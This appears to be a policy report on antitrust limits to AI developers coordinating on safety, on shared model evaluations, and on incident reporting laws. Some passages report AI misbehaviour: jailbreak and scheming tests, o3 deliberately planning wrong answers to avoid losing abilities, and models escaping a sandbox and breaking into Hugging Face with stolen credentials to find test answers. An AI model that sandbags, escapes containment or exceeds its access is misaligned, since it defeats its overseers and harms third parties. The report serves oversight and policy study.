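Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies did most of the coordinating on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less.

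The complaint also traces the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. This closely follows the law, which lets rivals lobby the government together. The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

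Much of the case therefore depends on whether four public statements amount to an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a proposal and does not announce a deal. It describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support, which suggests that Amodei didn't think he had already arranged them. The other companies could also praise his idea without promising to follow it. But a court could treat a proposal and three favourable replies on the same day as an offer and acceptance. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the companies slowed down because of the agreement, and that subscribers lost money as a result.

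None of the four companies had commented a day after the filing, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December. But even a weak antitrust case worries companies, because plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case, 20 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year and lose 5% of that value would lose $240 million in total. If the plaintiffs won, the defendants would owe $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant.

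### The request for a waiver

Amodei's essay set out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and let others confirm it, not as halting all training, but a shared limit on speed still raises the same legal problem as a pause.

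Amodei wanted help with antitrust law for the second step. He wrote that the government would not have to join the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman was thinking of common tests and Amodei of common limits on the pace of development.

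A waiver from a government agency would also give the companies only limited protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, can promise not to sue, but only Congress can stop subscribers from suing. Official encouragement wouldn't be enough either, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that tacit approval by federal officials does not make price fixing legal. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with the White House. Under the 1940 ruling, that accord would not protect them if they later agreed to a pause.

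Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, some senators had sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Two months later, antitrust experts were still arguing about whether Congress should pass such an exemption at all.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints those experts' answers without their names. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked whether rivals who agree to slow the release of new AI abilities need special protection. The most common answer was that such rivals need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions promptly, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought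 it would be better to regulate AI companies directly than to let them agree among themselves. A third pointed to the engineers' case and doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because companies would then ask them to weigh every other social goal too. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without formal permission.

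The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, so the answers show the range of respectable opinion better than they show how common each view is. The answers also don't address the problem that guidance does not prevent private lawsuits.

### Tools the companies already have

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. The attack report in the example above fits that reasoning well.

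The same agencies had published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and another to research collaborations that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. A group containing most of the leading AI developers would not have qualified for either. But companies lost an official explanation, with worked examples, of how the agencies would judge a joint project. By July 2026 the agencies were preparing new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

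The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection than either document, because Congress passed it and it applies to private lawsuits too. Under the Act, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit them to fix prices, organise a boycott or exchange customer lists.

The Act covers only some of what AI developers might share. It clearly covers technical traces of a break-in at developer A. A group that logs in normally and asks about nerve agents has not attacked a computer system in the usual sense, so a report about it may fall outside the Act. A dangerous ability that A finds in its own model is not a cyber threat. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which could leave out some warnings about model copying.

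The protection is also temporary. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a year later it was again close to expiring. A developer planning a ten-year exchange can't rely on a law that is renewed for such short periods.

Several other laws and procedures offer some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the partners register their project. It doesn't generally cover promises to restrict a partner's other research, so it suits a shared test but not an agreed pause. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department cleared an electricity research group's plan to share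 cybersecurity information. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between rivals for national defence, as it did with medical suppliers in 2020. But Congress designed that law to increase supplies in an emergency, and using it to slow production would stretch the law's purpose.

| Tool | What it suits | Effect on private antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 agency statement | Attack reports | None |
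| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Reports of cyber threats | Bars them for sharing done while the Act is in force |
| 1993 research Act | Joint research, common tests | Limits damages if partners register |
| Business review letter | One project, described in advance | None |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Coordination that the government sponsors | Gives participants a defence |

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

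### What the bank cases add

Competition law did not stop any of the bank schemes described earlier. The European Commission cleared Invidem even though its six owners were among the largest banks in the Nordic region. The banks were sharing the collection of customer documents but would still compete on loans, fees and service.

Competition law was one reason Invidem left risk ratings to each bank. An AI consortium could likewise share test results while each developer decides separately whether to release its model.

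The Nordic decision is good evidence that large rivals can get approval for shared compliance work, at least in Europe and when they bring the authority a specific plan. It offers little evidence about a pause, since the banks never proposed to delay a product.

### Obstacle or excuse?

Critics of the waiver doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger request than Amodei's narrow waiver. "Moat-digging" here means building a barrier against competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)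 calls the industry's request "a ruse".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Amodei's concern may be genuine, as Karpf acknowledged, but a slowdown tends to favour whoever is ahead. That is a good reason not to let the companies write the terms of their own exemption from competition law.

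The companies have also done a good deal without a waiver. The Forum's exchange and the White House accord both went ahead, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Amodei had disclosed a training delay at his own company. If antitrust law were the main deterrent to sharing attack reports, developers would share freely where the 2015 Act protects them and little elsewhere. The Forum doesn't publish the figures needed to test this. US banks share only modestly even with legal protection under section 314(b).

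One reason to take competition law seriously as an obstacle is that subscribers sued within a week of some public statements. Any general counsel who saw that would tell staff to be careful about private meetings on the pace of development. Competition also limits what one company can do alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took Anthropic to be saying in its stock-market filing that, apart from embedded evaluators, pacing had to be industry-wide. By his account, Anthropic also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself.

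Suppose pausing alone would cost a developer $5 billion in lost customers, while a joint pause would cost it $1 billion. A developer willing to spend $2 billion on safety would join a joint pause but would not pause alone, so antitrust law is what stops it from pausing. A developer willing to spend only $500 million would not pause either way, so the law only gives it an excuse. Outsiders can't directly tell these developers apart. The best available clue may be whether a developer is willing to accept a binding rule, since that leaves less room for excuses.

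Antitrust law is a modest obstacle to shared attack reports and common tests, and careful drafting can mostly remove it. Expense, embarrassment and weak incentives probably matter more, as they did for the banks. But antitrust law is a real barrier to a joint pause, and most of the Chamber's experts would keep that barrier.

A statute that limits each developer directly would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. The legislation would need the support of Congress and probably of President Trump, who rejected calls for AI regulation in September and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

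## Shared evaluations of AI models

A law that requires AI developers to assess their models' risks can be no more effective than the tests they use, and developers write most of those tests themselves. These tests, called evaluations, are sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers. Developers have tried sharing the work by testing one another's models, adopting a common set of questions, and letting an outside body do the testing.

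Developers can share less than banks can. If bank A correctly works out who owns the furniture importer, its answer is also true for bank B, because both banks have the same customer. If developer A finds that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, developer B learns nothing about its own model. A can give B the questions and the scoring software, but B still has to run the test. Only people who deal with the same model, such as its business customers, can reuse a result.

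### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through a public interface and normally turned on their reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests.

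| Tests | What OpenAI tried | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Tricking the model into revealing a password in its standing instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Jailbreaking | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mainly because of scoring errors |
| Hallucination | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more |
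| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt a model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall, and the two companies hardly differed |

The clearest weakness OpenAI found in the Claude models was that both sometimes answered a forbidden request rephrased as a question about the past, such as which tactics had worked best for promoting racism. OpenAI's o3 resisted this better, but o4-mini answered one such question, explaining how restaurants had faked their records for health inspectors.

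Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. It judged o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

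The exercise could not have delayed a release, because both companies tested models that were already on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, and it reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched problems it was already working on. Some of Anthropic's tests did cover areas unfamiliar to OpenAI, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Neither company dropped any of its own testing as a result, so in that respect the exercise was closer to a COSMIC warning than to a KYC utility.

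OpenAI called its 2025 joint safety study with Anthropic the first major exercise of its kind and hoped it would point the way for the industry. Neither company appears to have published a second one, though they came close to a new testing deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Rivalry is one difficulty, because a tester needs access to a rival's model and can use that access to study the rival's product. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models over alleged misuse, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*.

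### Scores that are hard to compare

OpenAI told readers not to treat its scores as a direct comparison, partly because it had built many of the tests against its own models. For one group of tests, people had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. An attack designed for one model may miss another's weaknesses, so Claude's good results on these tests probably overstate how well it resists attacks.

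OpenAI's models can also take a "developer message", which ranks above anything the user types and had no equivalent in the Claude models. In one test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. OpenAI left out the developer message to keep the comparison fair, but with it o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. The comparison therefore understated how well OpenAI's models resist attempts to get around their instructions in normal use.

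Scoring was also a problem because OpenAI used another AI model to grade the answers. In one case, a landlord asked how to keep families and disabled people out without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which gave lawful ways to screen tenants. Such errors occurred with every model but were more common for the Claude models, and OpenAI found them only by having people read many answers.

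Some differences between models reflect a choice about what good behaviour is. The Claude models declined most questions they were unsure of, while o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about real people but made up more information. Whoever designs a common test has to decide how many refusals count as much as one false answer, and developers may disagree, much as Singapore's banks could disagree about whether to identify owners at a 10% or 25% stake.

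Still, OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, which suggests that integration costs AI developers much less than it cost the banks. Suppose a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons costs $3 million to write, mostly in experts' time, and $300,000 to adapt and run on one developer's models. Six developers would spend $19.8 million working alone but $4.8 million sharing one test. Sharing would save money as long as adapting and running the test cost each developer less than $2.8 million, more than nine times the assumed figure. These figures are invented, but hard tests are expensive to write and comparatively cheap to run, so shared tests should meet the break-even condition that Singapore's utility failed.

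That saving disappears if every developer also keeps its own test, because the six would then spend $24.6 million. But unlike a bank's second check of the same passport, the second test is still useful, because different tests can find different dangers.

### One grade for many buyers

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, runs the most developed shared safety test, AILuminate, which it released in December 2024. The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide, hate, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts and lets developers practise on half of them, keeping the rest secret for the official test. It uses a set of AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the rules for that hazard.

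The grade mostly depends on how the model compares with a reference built from two openly available models. If the reference breaks the rules on 240 of 12,000 prompts (2%), a model with fewer than 120 failures would earn "Very Good", one with 120 to 360 "Good", and one with more than 720 "Poor". "Excellent" requires a failure rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 failures, regardless of the reference, and no model achieved it at the launch. Anthropic's Claude models earned "Very Good", as did small models from Google and Microsoft, while GPT-4o earned "Good".

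A hospital choosing a chatbot can use these grades without running any tests itself. If 5,000 businesses are considering the same model, one shared test can make up to 4,999 others unnecessary, and Swift's registry was worthwhile for the same reason. Without a common test, if one company's model fails 2% of its own test and a rival's fails 4% of a different one, a buyer can't tell which is safer. A small developer also gets a professional test that it could not afford to write.

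But AILuminate's first version tested models only with single text questions, so its results give little indication of how a model behaves after an hour of persuasion, or when it can run programs and use the internet. A grade of "Good" also means only that a model is about as safe as the reference models. MLCommons's grades are therefore most useful for ordinary products, and much less useful for judging the dangers that frontier developers worry about most.

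Members of the Frontier Model Forum share datasets of biology and hacking prompts for testing their models. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said it aimed to describe these resources later in the year, but that some of its material was too sensitive to publish. It has not disclosed how many prompts the datasets contain or how its members' models score on them, so buyers and regulators can't use the results.

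### Test questions wear out

Sharing a bank's record of who owns an importer doesn't make the record less accurate, but a test question becomes less useful once it enters a model's training data, because the model may then repeat a memorized answer.

Learning the items in a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts it has never seen, but has learned to refuse half of the prompts in a safety test. It fails only 5% of that test and looks twice as safe as it is, which makes its developer too confident. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that can really solve 30% of the problems, but has memorised the answers to 20% of them, scores 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. It looks more capable than it is, which makes its developer too cautious.

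The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model's fix must pass automatic checks. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after programmers had reviewed the problems, intending it to be more reliable than its predecessor. Developers used it widely to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. As a result, nobody could tell from a score alone how good a model was.

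Secret questions stay useful longer, but not indefinitely, because testing a model on a developer's computers means sending the questions there, where the developer could record them. The Forum's rules also create a conflict by letting members use shared information both to design tests and to train a model to close a safety gap. The same prompt can't serve both purposes, because a model trained on a prompt will pass it whether or not the underlying weakness remains.

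The risk of a leak grows with membership. If each member independently has a 10% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, a set held by one developer has a 90% chance of staying secret that year. The chance falls to 53% with six members and 12% with 20. Cifas, by contrast, becomes more useful as members join. Someone also has to keep writing new questions. If the $3 million test lasts 18 months, it costs $2 million a year, which gives developers more reason to split the bill but also makes it riskier to share the questions.

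### Outside testers

An outside body can hold the test questions for all developers and see material that no developer would show a rival. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR could comment on what the company had removed from the public version.

In May 2026, METR judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small and too loosely framed to be much use, and that the argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before automating it fully. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that its reviewers had seen some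 of this evidence only through other work with the company, and had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review the same month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

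Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the November assessment, saying that it could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, and it shows why rivals could not have done this review for each other. But public readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. METR is a small organisation that needs Anthropic's consent for access, and Anthropic decides what the public sees.

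Government institutes are in a stronger position. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024 the two published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases using public jailbreaks. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed.

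Both cases suggest that these tests find real problems, even in products their makers had already tested. But neither institute issues a pass or has the power to stop a release. The science is also unsettled. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on the gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models.

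### Accepting another's result

A bank may rely on another firm's check but remains responsible for any errors in it. AI law has hardly begun to address whether developers may rely on other firms' evaluations in the same way, or who is responsible for the errors. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators, but it does not prescribe a common test. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter across the US and abroad, so an early decision there about which evidence counts could be adopted elsewhere.

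The EU comes closer to a reliance rule in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. To use the exception, a developer must know a great deal about the earlier model, which it normally does only if the model is its own rather than a rival's.

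If a dangerous model passes a shared test and causes harm, the developer that released it will probably be the first held responsible. The developer could argue that it used the same test as everyone else, but US courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof. In a 1932 case, two barges sank in a storm after the tugs towing them missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. The tugs' owners argued that few other tugs carried radios, but the appeals court rejected this defense because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

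The tester could also be liable. In 1969 a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of a magazine that had given the shoes its seal of approval. A body that certified frontier models would therefore want insurance or a promise from developers to cover its losses, and either would add to the cost of sharing. It might also prefer to publish scores and let others judge the models, as the government institutes do.

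A developer that expects to be blamed whatever the shared test shows has good reason to keep running its own. Banks rechecked a KYC utility's files for the same reason. But repeating tests on AI models is worth more than rechecking customer files, so a sensible regulator would ask for a common test in addition to the developer's own.

### One test or many

The main argument against depending on a single test is that every developer would miss the same dangers. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and six developers' models all have it. On average, 1.2 of the models would pass whether the developers use one common test or six independent ones. But the chance that all six reach the public with the same flaw is 20% with the common test and less than one in 10,000 with independent tests. Separate tests also make it likely that somebody finds the danger and can warn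 the rest.

Real tests are less independent than that, because developers read the same research and hire the same experts. The 2025 exercise still gives the argument some support, since each company's tests covered things the other had not focused on.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 received information suggesting that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, and it then planned several wrong answers in its written reasoning. A shared test that never changes is easier to recognise, so this behaviour could distort every developer's results at once.

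The other danger is pressure to weaken the test. A developer whose model narrowly fails will argue that the question was unfair, and sometimes it will be right, as the grading errors show. Over several years, a body that depends on developers for money and access may concede too often. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators independently. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that doubts persist about the evaluators' independence.

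Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a self-regulatory body by early 2027, which they plan to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set common standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration, Stan reported.

The working group for the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up has not settled whether the organization should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but members of the group doubt CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry fear the standards could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. The first round of evaluations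 is not expected to include Meta, although its models could come under the standards later if they become capable enough.

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will have its own standards, and Stan noted that the auditors they hire have no deadline for finishing their work.

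## AI incident databases and reporting duties

AI incident databases collect reports of what has gone wrong with AI systems so that developers, buyers and regulators can avoid a repeat. The largest are public and draw mostly on news reports. Since 2025, the EU and several US states have passed or begun to apply rules that require developers to report certain incidents to a government office. Companies have little reason to volunteer their own failures, because a report helps rivals and gives injured customers evidence for a lawsuit. If the banks' experience is a good guide, companies will probably submit few reports voluntarily, and most reports will come from legal requirements.

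### Two databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and a non-profit now runs it. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and human editors review it. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, an average of about 770 a year (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The number of incidents is smaller because several reports often describe the same event.

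*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A voice-cloning scam counts as near harm if a bank employee steps in when the victim is about to send money. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

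The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event, and the monitor picks out the events that involve AI harms or hazards. It listed about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 and 18,935 in early November, an increase of about 22 a day. At that rate, it adds as many entries in five weeks as the AI Incident Database adds reports in a year.

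The growing total of recorded incidents doesn't show that AI is becoming more harmful. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth comes from journalists writing more about AI. McGregor compares this to self-driving cars, which can cause more crashes in total while becoming safer per mile. If incidents double while use triples, incidents per use fall by a third. But nobody has a reliable count of how much people use most AI systems.

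### What the news leaves out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone must recognise that an AI system failed, and the record must reach someone who reports it. The biases at each stage multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people recognised half of all AI failures, told an outsider about a fifth of those, and journalists covered a tenth of what they heard, the database would contain 1% of the failures. A chatbot that shocks English-speaking social media users will pass every stage more easily than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with few reporters.

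Researchers who use the databases describe the same gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections and warned that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to investors. OpenAI, which is not listed, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect ChatGPT's popularity and the press attention OpenAI receives as much as ChatGPT's safety. Coverage may also decline as AI becomes routine, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of rising public attention.

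The biggest gap is near-misses inside companies. The AI Incident Database accepts only publicly documented events, and its editors don't usually count an event as near harm if the system's own safeguard stopped it. A developer whose monitoring software catches a model copying itself to another server would therefore have nothing to submit, although rivals would badly want to know. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the database's entries as occurring before a system's release and 51% as intentionally caused. The most common type of system involved makes deepfake videos. Much of the database therefore records what outsiders did with AI tools.

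The entries are also hard to classify consistently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes. They found that some kinds of incident are ambiguous however carefully editors work, because public sources seldom reveal the cause. In 2016 users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist posts. McGregor files Tay under security, because people attacked the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a 2016 entry, apparently the same one, whose listed cause was "distributional bias", a fault in what the model learned, which calls for a different fix.

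### Four duties to report

Legal reporting duties can cover incidents that journalists never hear about. The EU's AI Act imposes one such duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act impose reporting duties on frontier developers, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

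| Duty | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | No routine publication |
| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | No routine publication |
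| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, the reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents.

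The duty on high-risk systems was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty on general-purpose models was not postponed, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. The Act requires these developers to report "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice sets the specific deadlines. A draft of the code also called for reports to include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The Commission does not appear to have published any reports or issued any fines under this duty.

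California's definition is narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, count four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The harm required ranges from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

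Developers need to report little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state exempts the reports from its public-records law. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the public does not yet know how many reports the state has received.

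### An attack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked the sandbox to the outside and used it to escape. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into it with stolen credentials. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

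Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the event may fall outside that exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke an escape, but they doubt that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An Office of Emergency Services official told an Assembly hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

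Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for requiring conclusions before the evidence exists. A regulator often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much the risk rose, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to start that investigation, so a developer that must answer those questions before reporting can reasonably decide it has nothing to file.

The European code of practice would probably have covered the attack, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said whether the company filed a report.

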